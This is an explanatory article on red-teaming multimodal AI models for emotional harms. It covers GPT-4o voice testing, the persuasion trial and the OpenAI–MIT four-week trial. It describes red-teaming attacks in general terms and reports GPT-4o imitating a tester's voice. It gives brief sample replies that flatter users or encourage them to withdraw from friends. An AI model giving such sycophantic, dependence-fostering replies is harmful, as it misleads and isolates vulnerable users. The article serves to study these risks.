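# Red-teaming of multimodal AI models for social and emotional risks before release

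## What is tested, and why ordinary red-teaming misses it

In red-teaming, people or other AI models deliberately probe a model for harmful behaviour, usually before its release. Most testers look for dangerous content, such as weapon instructions, hate speech or working scams. Since about 2024, some developers have also looked for social and emotional harms, in which a person grows attached to the model, comes to depend on it, or withdraws from other people because of it. These harms have become a more pressing concern with multimodal models, which take in and produce speech and images as well as text, because a warm voice that answers within a third of a second is much closer to human company than a page of text is.

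### Red-teaming as a test for misuse

Red-teaming comes from military war-gaming, where a "red team" played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Cybersecurity teams later used it to simulate break-ins. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace this history and argue that, because of it, AI testers tend to picture the threat as a malicious person trying to break the system. They interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts for large language models (LLMs). Twenty described the job as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. Nineteen concentrated on single-turn tests, with one prompt and one reply. The sample is mostly academic (fifteen doctoral students, three people from industry) and leaves out specialists in multimodal testing, so it is better evidence of how researchers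 test models than of what a large company does before a launch.

In a typical test, the tester sends the model a series of forbidden requests, often wrapped in an "attack", a piece of text meant to defeat the model's training to refuse. A grader then marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The grader may be a person, a program that searches for phrases of refusal, or an automated grader, which is a language model that scores replies against a written policy or rubric. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this figure in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed.

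That yes-or-no mark can combine two questions that Wan and colleagues separate: whether the model did what was asked, and whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. They describe a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, noting that the story was false. A search for refusal phrases counts the joke as a successful attack, but a human reader might well not. Still, both questions have a reasonable answer as long as the danger lies in the text, as it does with working instructions for a bomb, which are dangerous whoever reads them.

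### Harm without an attacker

Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city talks to a voice assistant every evening. She asks for nothing forbidden. The model comforts her, takes her side in a quarrel at work and tells her it is glad she came back. Each of these replies would pass a safety test on its own. Two months later she has stopped returning her friends' calls, and a grader reviewing the conversations would struggle to identify which reply caused this. Another person might have had much the same conversations and gained the confidence to join a choir.

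*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this sort of damage an interaction harm. It can be compositional, when each reply looks benign but their repetition causes harm. It can also be emergent, when the troubling behaviour appears only after several turns, so a test of the opening reply misses it. Longer tests exist, but most of those that Ibrahim and colleagues found in earlier reviews assume a malicious user rather than an ordinary one. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about repeated replies from AI companions. A single supportive reply may be quite appropriate, but many such replies, all encouraging the user to withdraw from other people, may strengthen a harmful dependence.

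Who the user is matters as much as the number of turns. A standard set of prompts represents one "universal" user, but real users differ in age, mental state, and whether they treat the chatbot as a friend or a tool. Models also adapt to what they infer about the user, so the same model may behave somewhat differently with different people.

Grading a model's replies also doesn't measure their effects on people. A grader can label a reply empathetic without knowing whether it made anyone dependent. It is also unclear when dependence becomes excessive. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers have a fairly clear threshold when people use AI for factual decisions, where reliance becomes overreliance if the person accepts wrong or harmful advice. Comfort has no comparable wrong answer, so they look at the character of the reliance rather than its amount, particularly whether it has become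 compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy.

Single-reply tests can still be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues note that once an experiment with people has linked a particular behaviour to a particular effect, developers can use a cheap fixed test for that behaviour instead of measuring the effect directly. Without such evidence, a developer that grades replies for "encouraging dependence" is relying on its own theory of what encourages dependence.

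### Five terms

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to a machine. Suppose a user asks, "Did I wear you out yesterday?" and the model answers, "A little, but I always have energy for you." The user is anthropomorphizing the model, and the model's answer is a human-like cue that invites more of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term anthropomorphic design for cases where developers deliberately build in such cues, such as a name, a voice or talk of feelings. People need little encouragement to anthropomorphize. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA, a far simpler program, credited it with understanding and empathy, and researchers still call this the ELIZA effect.

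Attachment is a felt bond with the AI. A user might say, "I've been looking forward to telling you about the interview," and the model might reply, "I'd like to hear how it went." This exchange is not a problem. Nguyen and colleagues hold that attachment or affection toward an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's wellbeing, so a test that counts every sign of affection as a failure would measure the wrong thing.

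Emotional reliance is attachment or dependence strong enough to harm the user's wellbeing, obligations or relationships with people. For example, a user says, "I cancelled on my sister again, you're easier to talk to," and the model replies, "Then stay. I'm never too busy for you." OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets a similar threshold, at signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of those same things. Usage varies, however, and Nguyen and colleagues use "emotional reliance" for any use of an AI for emotional support and "emotional overreliance" for the harmful pattern.

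A persona is the stable character that a model presents through its voice, warmth, humour and claims about itself. If a user asks "Who am I talking to?", one model might laugh and say, "Someone who was hoping you'd call," while a model with a drier persona would say it is an AI system and ask what the user needs. When OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational in November 2025, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) raised the concern that more humanlike behaviour could lead to unhealthy attachments, especially among isolated or vulnerable people.

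Sycophancy is putting agreement or flattery ahead of the truth or the user's interests. For example, a user says, "All my friends say I shouldn't put my savings into this," and the model replies, "Your friends don't have your vision." The user may prefer this answer to an honest one, which makes sycophancy hard to detect with satisfaction ratings.

Persona and sycophancy appear in the model's output, so a grader can look for them directly in a transcript. Anthropomorphism, attachment and emotional reliance happen in the person using the model, and a transcript contains at most traces of them.

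### Three ways to build a voice

OpenAI has given ChatGPT three generations of voice systems, each with a different design, and each has removed some of the awkwardness that made it clear the user was talking to a machine.

The first was a chain of three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a text model wrote an answer, and a third model turned the answer into synthetic speech. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* reports that replies were slow and robotic and that information was lost at the hand-offs. Tone is the obvious loss, since "I'm fine" said with a laugh and "I'm fine" said through tears reach the text model as the same two words. The chain was convenient for safety testers in one way, because both sides of the conversation passed through text, which they could examine with existing text tests.

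A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without a separate transcription step. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, introduced in 2024, worked this way. It ran on GPT-4o, a single neural network for text, sound and images that OpenAI put through four phases of expert testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on the model's safety tests at launch, gives an average response time to audio of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232, similar to human conversation. The model can process and produce intonation, so a user's hesitant voice can affect the answer, and the model can speak the answer softly. The card warns that such audio may make people more inclined to anthropomorphize the model.

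Advanced Voice Mode still worked in turns, though. It waited for silence before answering, and a pause for thought or a passing car could make it speak at the wrong moment. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani, describes the dilemma of the small "turn detector" models in earlier voice systems. If the model predicted too early that the user had finished, the system cut them off, but if it waited too long, the response felt sluggish.

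A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so the conversation has no fixed turns. GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, became ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026, after OpenAI had added tests built for spoken conversation. Many times a second, it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause or call a tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that says "mhmm" or "yeah" while users talk, keeps up a quick back-and-forth, and stays silent when they need a moment to think.

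Listening sounds such as "mhmm" add no facts to a conversation, but between people they signal attention and often sympathy. They are hard to fit into a test that grades replies because they are barely replies. An "mhmm" is harmless while a user describes a holiday, but much less so while the user describes a plan to cut off their family. To tell the difference, a grader has to know what the user was saying at that moment.

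### The model, the person and society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts tests into three layers by what they examine. The capability layer covers the model and its outputs in isolation. The human-interaction layer covers the people who use the model, including their aims, their circumstances and the effects on them. The systemic layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment.

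The framework's own example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them and in what setting, and whether they harm public knowledge depends on factors such as the state of fact-checking institutions. The framework also applies fairly easily to emotional risk. A tester can check whether a model tells a lonely user that it loves them, but only a study of people can show whether users who hear this see less of their friends. Neither method can establish whether friendships weaken across a society in which millions of people have such conversations.

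Weidinger and colleagues argue that no layer is enough on its own. Capability tests give early warning but leave out the context that determines whether harm follows. Studies of users can miss effects that are too small to detect in individuals or that arise only at scale. Systemic effects may stay unknown until after release, so until then developers must rely on forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies. Developers can work on all three layers at once, but before launch they largely can't test the systemic layer, and testing the human-interaction layer is practical mainly for developers willing to spend weeks studying people.

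All of this is harder when a model combines several media. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but abusive beside a picture of a group of people. Tone of voice can also change what words convey, but "I'll miss you" looks the same in a transcript whether it is spoken in a flat synthetic voice or with a catch in the breath. Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023. Three quarters covered text output, while only four public ones targeted audio and none targeted video. That count is three years old, but it means that a developer preparing a voice launch in 2024 had few existing tests to use.

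### Where the evidence comes from

Four sources of evidence recur in work on these risks, and they answer different questions.

- Expert testers are people with relevant knowledge, for instance of psychology or child safety, who explore an unreleased model and try to make it misbehave. They can show that a behaviour is possible, including one that nobody had thought to look for.
- Simulated users are language models instructed to play a person in conversation with the model under test. They can show how the model behaves over many turns along a path that the tester controls, even in scenarios too risky for real volunteers.
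- Trials with recruited people can show cause and effect, provided that the researchers assign participants at random to different versions of the model. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* gives this as the purpose of such a trial, with loneliness and emotional dependence among the outcomes.
- Records of real use can show what people do when no researcher has set them a task, in numbers large enough to catch rare cases.

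Each source of evidence has weaknesses. A few dozen experts cannot establish how often a behaviour will occur among millions of users, and an expert paid to probe a model is unlikely to become emotionally attached to it. A simulated user has no real friendships that the model could harm, and Ibrahim and colleagues add that simulations can misrepresent and oversimplify marginalised groups. Trials are expensive and somewhat artificial, and ethics limits how much harm researchers may risk causing. Records of use raise privacy problems, are mostly held by the companies, and rarely show whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it. Adding surveys helps in part, because researchers can learn how the users felt.

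Developers often report similar-looking numbers from two kinds of measurement. Offline evaluations test a model on a fixed set of prompts or conversations, without live users, while online measurements estimate how often a behaviour occurs in live use. OpenAI selects conversations for its offline sets that are likely to produce bad responses, and it cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A model that fails in one in ten of those conversations might fail far less often in daily use.

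Data from real use comes too late to inform the release decision unless the developer staggers the launch. In a staged release, a small group gets the product first (an alpha), then wider groups, and the developer collects data along the way. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats pre-release interaction tests as a complement to research with human participants, not a replacement, partly because many effects develop over repeated use. A three-week alpha, for example, would miss dependence that takes months to form.

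## GPT-4o's voice mode, 2024: four phases of expert testing

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that accepted text and images and replied in text. It held back the voice mode, writing in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) that audio presented "a variety of novel risks". A small group of paying users got the voice mode that summer, and OpenAI planned a wider launch for the autumn. The system card of August 8 describes the testing behind both the text and voice releases, and focuses mainly on speech.

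### Who tested, and on what

More than 100 outside testers took part. Between them they spoke 45 languages, came from 29 countries and worked in fields ranging from chemistry and cybersecurity to psychology, anthropology and child safety. From early March to late June 2024, OpenAI gave them successive versions of the model and asked them to look for unexpected abilities, assess new risks and try to break the safeguards while engineers were still building them. The card lists thirteen areas they covered. Most are familiar from text models, such as illegal content, misinformation, bias and fraud, and one is "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks".

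The work had four phases, each with a more complete model than the last.

| Phase | Testers | Model took in | Model produced | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | audio, text | audio, text | one turn |
| 2 | 30 | audio, images, text | audio, text | one turn and several turns |
| 3 | 65 | audio, images, text | audio, images, text | several turns |
| 4 | 65 | audio, video | audio | several turns, in real time |

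The ten people in the first phase worked with early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through development. The versions tested in the second phase had early safeguards, those in the third had improved ones, and in the fourth the testers compared candidates for release. The four groups add up to 170, so many people presumably took part more than once. Testers could not have noticed behaviours that take several turns to develop until the second phase, so the first phase could not have revealed most of what matters in emotional reliance.

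In the first three phases, testers used an internal OpenAI tool. In the fourth, they talked to the model through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, to get what OpenAI calls the "real user experience". Phone conversations include interruptions, traffic noise and coughs, and a speech model can react badly to all of them. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible recordings, which the app tends to send when someone coughs or uses it hands-free in a noisy car. Live speech also involves more turns than typing, and more of them are cut off or garbled. Testers are less likely to encounter these conditions in a purpose-built tool.

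The card gives no figure for how long any one person talked to the model, and the whole programme lasted less than four months. A pattern that affects one user in a thousand would have only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing even once among a hundred people.

### Turning findings into measurements

OpenAI built several repeatable tests from the experts' findings to measure how often a fault occurred and whether a fix had worked. It sometimes reused the experts' recordings to see whether a safeguard worked across different voices and examples. In one case, a program that checks whose voice the model is using performed unevenly on the testers' multilingual recordings. Automated graders, human labellers or both checked the model's replies for things such as policy violations and refusals.

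OpenAI also had a large stock of older safety tests, all in writing. It converted them with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech system:

1. Voice Engine read a written test prompt aloud.
2. GPT-4o heard the recording and answered in speech.
3. A grader scored the text of the answer and ignored the sound, except in tests where the sound itself was the problem, such as voice imitation.

This method saved work at a time when hardly any public tests for audio existed, and it showed fairly well that when the model refuses a dangerous request in writing, it also refuses it in speech. According to the card's appendix, the model avoided unsafe output in 99% of text tests and 100% of audio tests. A table in the body of the PDF version lists 95% and 93% instead, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but in both sets of figures speech did about as well as text. OpenAI also repeated safety tests with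 27 human voices from a wide range of countries, all speaking English, and found no difference in the model's behaviour.

The card notes that prompts read by a synthetic voice may not represent real users' intonation and emotional tone, background noise, or several people speaking at once. Transcripts of the model's output also can't record sound effects or a change of voice. OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that the safeguards weakened when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. The converted tests covered none of these conditions. The filter against erotic speech had a similar weakness, since it checked a transcript of the user's request, and OpenAI notes that it hadn't designed the safeguard to cover moans or other wordless sounds.

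Losing tone of voice matters more in tests for attachment. A user might say "I suppose I'll go to bed, then" in a tone that makes it clear they hope the model will object. Voice Engine would probably read the line as a routine goodnight. If the model replied "Already?" and sounded disappointed, the grader would receive only the text, which seems harmless.

### Risks with numbers, and attachment without them

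OpenAI made substantial progress against the imitation of users' voices once it had decided to measure the risk. In a recording that accompanies the OpenAI card, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI responded by training the model to use only preset voices, which it had made with actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that checks the output as the model speaks and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the preset one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 100% of real deviations (its recall). Of its alarms, 96% were correct in English and 95% in other languages (its precision). About one alarm in 25 in English was therefore false and cut a conversation short unnecessarily.

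OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by their voices, because a model that can name a stranger from a voice clip threatens privacy. An early version refused correctly 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. OpenAI tested whether the model was too cautious by asking it to name the source of famous quotations, which it should do. Correct answers rose from 70% to 83%.

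The card discusses attachment much later, in a chapter on societal impacts. During early testing by red-teamers and people inside the company, OpenAI observed users "using language that might indicate forming connections with the model". The card gives one example: "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these instances seemed benign but warranted research over longer periods and with more varied users.

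That is thin evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how many people said such things, how long they had been using the model, or whether people who typed to it wrote similar things. The sentence is also ambiguous, since a tester about to lose access might have said it as a joke or out of politeness. At most it is a sign of attachment, not of emotional reliance. It does show that people could speak to the model this way within a few months, in a work setting, without being asked to grow fond of it.

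OpenAI says more about where this might lead than about the finding itself. Users might need less human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. Long use might also change users' manners, because the model lets them interrupt whenever they like, which would be rude between people. A model that remembers details of users' lives and completes tasks for them could also lead them to depend on it. These are all hypotheses, and the chapter contains no experiments on them.

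Attachment also could not have affected the launch decision under OpenAI's formal rules. The company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for catastrophic risks, then covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each on a scale from low to critical, and could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Attachment had no rating, threshold or safeguard of its own. OpenAI discussed it as a societal impact, although it belongs mainly to the human-interaction layer in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme, which a developer can study before launch.

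This is defensible, because in mid-2024 OpenAI had no accepted measure of attachment to a voice model, and an arbitrary threshold could have given false reassurance. OpenAI also committed to further study when it published the observation, and it later returned to the subject with MIT researchers in a four-week randomised trial alongside *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

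### The persuasion trial

OpenAI measured how GPT-4o's voice affected listeners in only one area, persuasion. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where three forecasting groups all considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment couldn't sway a close election. Some participants heard a political audio clip and others held a conversation, and OpenAI compared GPT-4o with a human speaker in both formats. It measured the shift in participants' party preference in a hypothetical election immediately afterward and again a week later.

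GPT-4o was less persuasive than people in both formats. Its clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. The web version of the card also gives the underlying effects without labels, but readers can use the two percentages to match each figure to its group.

| Format and speaker | Effect at once | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
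| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip voiced by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip voiced by a human | 7.82% | 1.19% |

Most of the effect disappeared within a week, regardless of who was speaking. OpenAI played participants the opposing arguments only after they had completed the second survey, so the debriefing can't have caused the decline. The voice counted as low risk under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance. The text version was at the low end of medium risk because its articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writers in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall.

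These results apply to people who have just started listening to the voice. They can't show how much the same voice would influence someone who had confided in it every night for three months and might have come to rely on it emotionally. Red-teamers had also worried that false claims would be more convincing if someone instructed the model to speak with emotion, and it is unclear from the card whether the voice in the trial did so.

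The design still had most of what the work on attachment lacked. OpenAI recruited thousands of people, compared the model with a human, fixed its thresholds beforehand and checked again later. It could have asked the same participants whether they felt close to the voice or wanted to talk to it again. Their answers would have given OpenAI a first comparison between its model and a human stranger, though one conversation wouldn't have been enough to reveal dependence.

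### The demo and the Sky voice

OpenAI demonstrated the new voice publicly in May, well before the experts finished testing. The reaction centred on Sky, one of five voices that ChatGPT had offered since September 2023. The actor Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, said in a statement in Fortune (2024) that she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at how closely the voice in the demo resembled her own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, and she had declined. He approached her team again three days before the demo, and responded to the demo with a one-word post, "her". OpenAI stopped using Sky on May 19, after Johansson's lawyers wrote to Altman.

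OpenAI denied copying Johansson's voice, and the available records support that denial. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, cites documents, recordings and interviews indicating that OpenAI hired Sky's actor months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The actor's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film. Lawyers still disagreed about whether Johansson would have a case, partly because of Altman's post and his second approach to her.

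The argument over consent and likeness also revealed how OpenAI had designed the persona. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company and its casting directors wanted a warm, engaging, charismatic and approachable voice "that inspires trust". More than 400 actors applied in under a week. They auditioned with sample ChatGPT replies, including some from chats about a user's day. Johansson's account fits this aim. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, she recalled that Altman thought her voice would be "comforting to people".

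Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, told the Post that she had worked with a film director on ChatGPT's personality. If a user asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, she wanted it to refuse gently and set a clear boundary. The director's answer, as printed in The Spokesman-Review, was that in matters of the heart the user should "consider me a cheerleader not a participant".

OpenAI chose its voices for warmth and trust, and wrote at least one limit into the character. Two tests that a developer could run on these choices are absent from the system card. One would compare a warm voice with a neutral one to see which people grow more attached to. The other would have a user keep asking the girlfriend question for an hour to see whether the model still politely refuses.

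### From a delayed alpha to a wide launch

OpenAI had planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, in late June. On June 25 it postponed this alpha by a month, and 9to5Google (2024) reported that the full release would come towards the fall. The company's stated reasons, in VentureBeat, included improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". It also wanted to improve the user experience and prepare its servers for millions of people talking in real time, but attachment was not among these reasons.

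According to heise online's *OpenAI*, the purpose of the alpha was to collect feedback. OpenAI also used it to keep risky features out. For example, it instructed the model not to sing at all, as a precaution against reproducing copyrighted music.

Each stage could supply a different kind of evidence. The demo gave OpenAI public reactions to a voice, mostly from people who had never used it. Expert testing found faults and a few remarks that sounded like affection. The alpha was OpenAI's first chance to observe people using the voice for their own purposes, at home or in the car, without instructions to look for problems. But these users were paying subscribers, so they probably included few of the people most at risk from a talking companion. The system card came out during the alpha and contains no figures from it.

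The wider launch brought in a much larger and more varied group of users, who had time to form habits. Until then, OpenAI could not compare large numbers of heavy and light voice users, or ask users how they felt after months of conversation.

### Did OpenAI cut the testing short?

That summer the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through the new Preparedness tests to meet a May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Staff squeezed the tests into a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

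A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the one-week schedule and agreed that it had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. He described dry runs in the weeks before and a fallback plan to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. He also said the company was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and pointed out that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

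A Financial Times report, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates to April 2025, described cuts to the time and resources OpenAI gave to safety testing in general. It isn't evidence about GPT-4o's launch a year earlier.

The disputed week of testing came before the text launch. OpenAI's risk scorecard for that release is dated May 8, five days before the launch, and by then more than 70 outside experts had tested the model. Outside testing of the voice mode continued for roughly six more weeks, and OpenAI then delayed the alpha past its planned date, partly to improve refusals. The charge of haste is therefore much weaker against the voice launch. Extra days alone would not have produced a result on attachment for either launch, because the Preparedness tests didn't include it and OpenAI had no measure for it.

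## The OpenAI and MIT trial, 2025: four weeks of voice and text

OpenAI had noted a few affectionate remarks during GPT-4o's testing, but these couldn't show whether the voice changed the people who used it. To find out, the company worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial with 981 people and a parallel study of ordinary ChatGPT use. The partners announced both in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), led by MIT researchers, reports the trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, led by OpenAI staff, covers the study of ordinary use and also summarises the trial.

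### Nine versions of the same month

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a service that finds study participants, and paid $100 to those who finished. Each person received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit, for 28 days. An ethics board approved the plan, and the researchers registered their main questions in advance, after a pilot with about 100 users.

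The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three forms of the chatbot:

- Text, with voice mode disabled.
- A neutral voice, which was Advanced Voice Mode with an added instruction to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep its emotions in check.
- An engaging voice, with an instruction to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions.

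They also assigned the topic of conversation at random. A third of the participants got a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." Another third got a non-personal one, such as "Help me learn how to save money and budget effectively." The rest had open-ended conversations with no prompt. Combining the three forms with the three kinds of conversation made nine groups. An average of 109 people finished in each group, with 99 in the smallest. Participants who used voice were assigned either Ember, which resembles a male speaker, or Sol, which resembles a female one.

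The two voices differed only in a few sentences of their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The text group kept ChatGPT's ordinary personality, so the text and voice groups differed in personality as well as medium. When the researchers later searched the trial's transcripts for emotional cues, they found that the text model produced more of them than either the neutral or the engaging voice. People in the voice groups could also type to the chatbot, because the platform had no way to stop them, and this would tend to shrink any difference between voice and text.

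### Four questionnaires

The trial had four main outcomes, each the average of several answers on an existing scale.

| Outcome | Scale | Range | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | How often a statement such as "I lack companionship" applies |
| Contact with people ("socialization") | LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | For example, how many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month |
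| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | Signs such as intense longing or a loss of autonomy |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | Signs of addiction, such as preoccupation with ChatGPT or loss of control over using it |

A lower score is worse on the contact scale, while a higher score is worse on the other three. The contact scale counts relatives and friends, not the hours spent with them, so a woman who sees the same four friends for half as long might get the same score. The dependence scale comes from research on relationships between people, and one of its criteria is intense longing for a partner. A person could rely heavily on a chatbot for comfort without feeling that longing.

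The researchers measured loneliness and contact with other people before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. Any effect a voice had on those two measures in the first few days would already be in the baseline. Participants also rated their mood after each daily session and answered a longer questionnaire every week.

### The effect of voice and topic

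On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks and had less contact with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The season or taking part in a study could have caused both.

The random assignment allows a better comparison between the groups. Fang and colleagues reported several differences in the first version of their trial paper. The OpenAI-led paper summarises these differences, giving their direction and statistical significance but not their sizes.

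| Comparison | Reported difference in the first version |
|---|---|
| Either voice against text, at equal time of use | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use |
| Neutral voice against text, among longer users | Less contact with people, more problematic use |
| Personal against open-ended talk, at equal time of use | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use |
| Personal against open-ended talk, among longer users | No significant difference |

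In the first two rows, the researchers compared people who used the chatbot a little with people who used it a lot. Voice looked better than text among light users, but the advantage faded among heavy users, mostly those with the neutral voice. Press readers could easily take this to mean that voice helps people at first and harms them later, but the researchers weren't describing a change over the four weeks.

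Comparing participants "at equal time of use" raises a further problem. The researchers assigned the voice, but participants decided how long to talk to it, and the voice may have influenced that decision. Among the tenth of participants who used their accounts most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set task. Suppose an engaging voice keeps many contented people talking for twenty minutes a day, while only the loneliest people type to the text model for that long. Among the twenty-minute users, those with the voice will be less lonely than those with text, even if the voice did nothing for anyone's loneliness. Adjusting for time of use, which participants chose after they were assigned a condition, therefore removes part of the protection against bias that randomising gave.

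The measure of time was also rough. The researchers could add up the length of audio clips, but they couldn't measure how long someone spent composing a typed message. To treat text and voice alike, they counted the full gap between two messages if it was under a minute, and 15 seconds if it was longer. They checked this rule against real audio and found it tended to underestimate use. They also warn that it may distort the comparison between text and voice, for instance when someone types one long question that a speaker would have split into several.

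The researchers later revised the paper and removed the differences between groups from its conclusions. The revised version, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions on any of the four outcomes. This is the result to rely on, so the trial supports neither the claim that ChatGPT's voice protects people from loneliness nor the claim that it makes them dependent.

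The trial doesn't prove that voice has no effect. About 327 people finished in each of the three forms. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives a four-in-five chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people). Comparing two of the nine small groups gives the same chance only for a difference of about 0.38. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make the test somewhat more sensitive, but the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which might matter a good deal across hundreds of millions of users.

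The instructions made the model's engaging voice give more emotional cues than its neutral one, but users who heard the engaging voice didn't clearly give more themselves. If OpenAI had graded only the model's half of the transcripts, it would have found a marked difference between the two personas and might have assumed that users differed too. Later trials vary a model's warmth more directly.

### Heavy use as cause or effect

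The clearest pattern in the data is that contact with other people fell and emotional dependence rose in the most active groups. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers required 140 minutes of use over the month but did not assign any time beyond that. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the minimum, while a few used it far longer. The revised paper also links heavier voluntary use to worse outcomes.

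Some newspapers and websites took this as proof of harm. Vice ran the headline "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It", according to MIT Media Lab's list of press coverage, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*. New Atlas wrote more cautiously that heavy use was "tied to" loneliness and dependence.

*Investigating Affective Use* works through one example of why the careful wording is right. It uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship:

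1. People who had less contact with others at the start used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09 between starting contact and time of use).
2. People who used the chatbot more lost more contact over the month (−0.217 between time of use and change in contact).
3. People who had less contact at the start tended to gain some (−0.069 between starting contact and change in contact).

The first correlation suggests that people with few friends turn to the chatbot, and the second, on its own, suggests that the chatbot displaces friends. Together they seem to imply that isolated people should have become more isolated, but the third correlation is in the opposite direction. The researchers suspect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move back towards the average when measured again. Someone who fills in the first questionnaire after an unusually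 solitary month will probably report more contact next time, regardless of how they use ChatGPT.

A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might stop seeing the friends she shared with her partner and talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night. Her data would look the same as those of someone the chatbot had drawn away from her friends. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found that longer use predicted less social contact at the end of the trial, even after they adjusted for contact at the start. That adjustment accounts for people who were already isolated when they enrolled, but not for a break-up halfway through.

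The correlations are also small. Squaring −0.217 gives about 0.05, so time spent using the chatbot accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between people in how their contact with others changed. The rest comes from other factors, including the noise in any questionnaire.

The links with personality and attitudes have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues reported that people with a stronger tendency to become attached ended up lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign participants a level of trust. Trust may lead to dependence, but someone who already depends on a chatbot also has good reason to call it trustworthy.

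### Counting emotional cues in ordinary use

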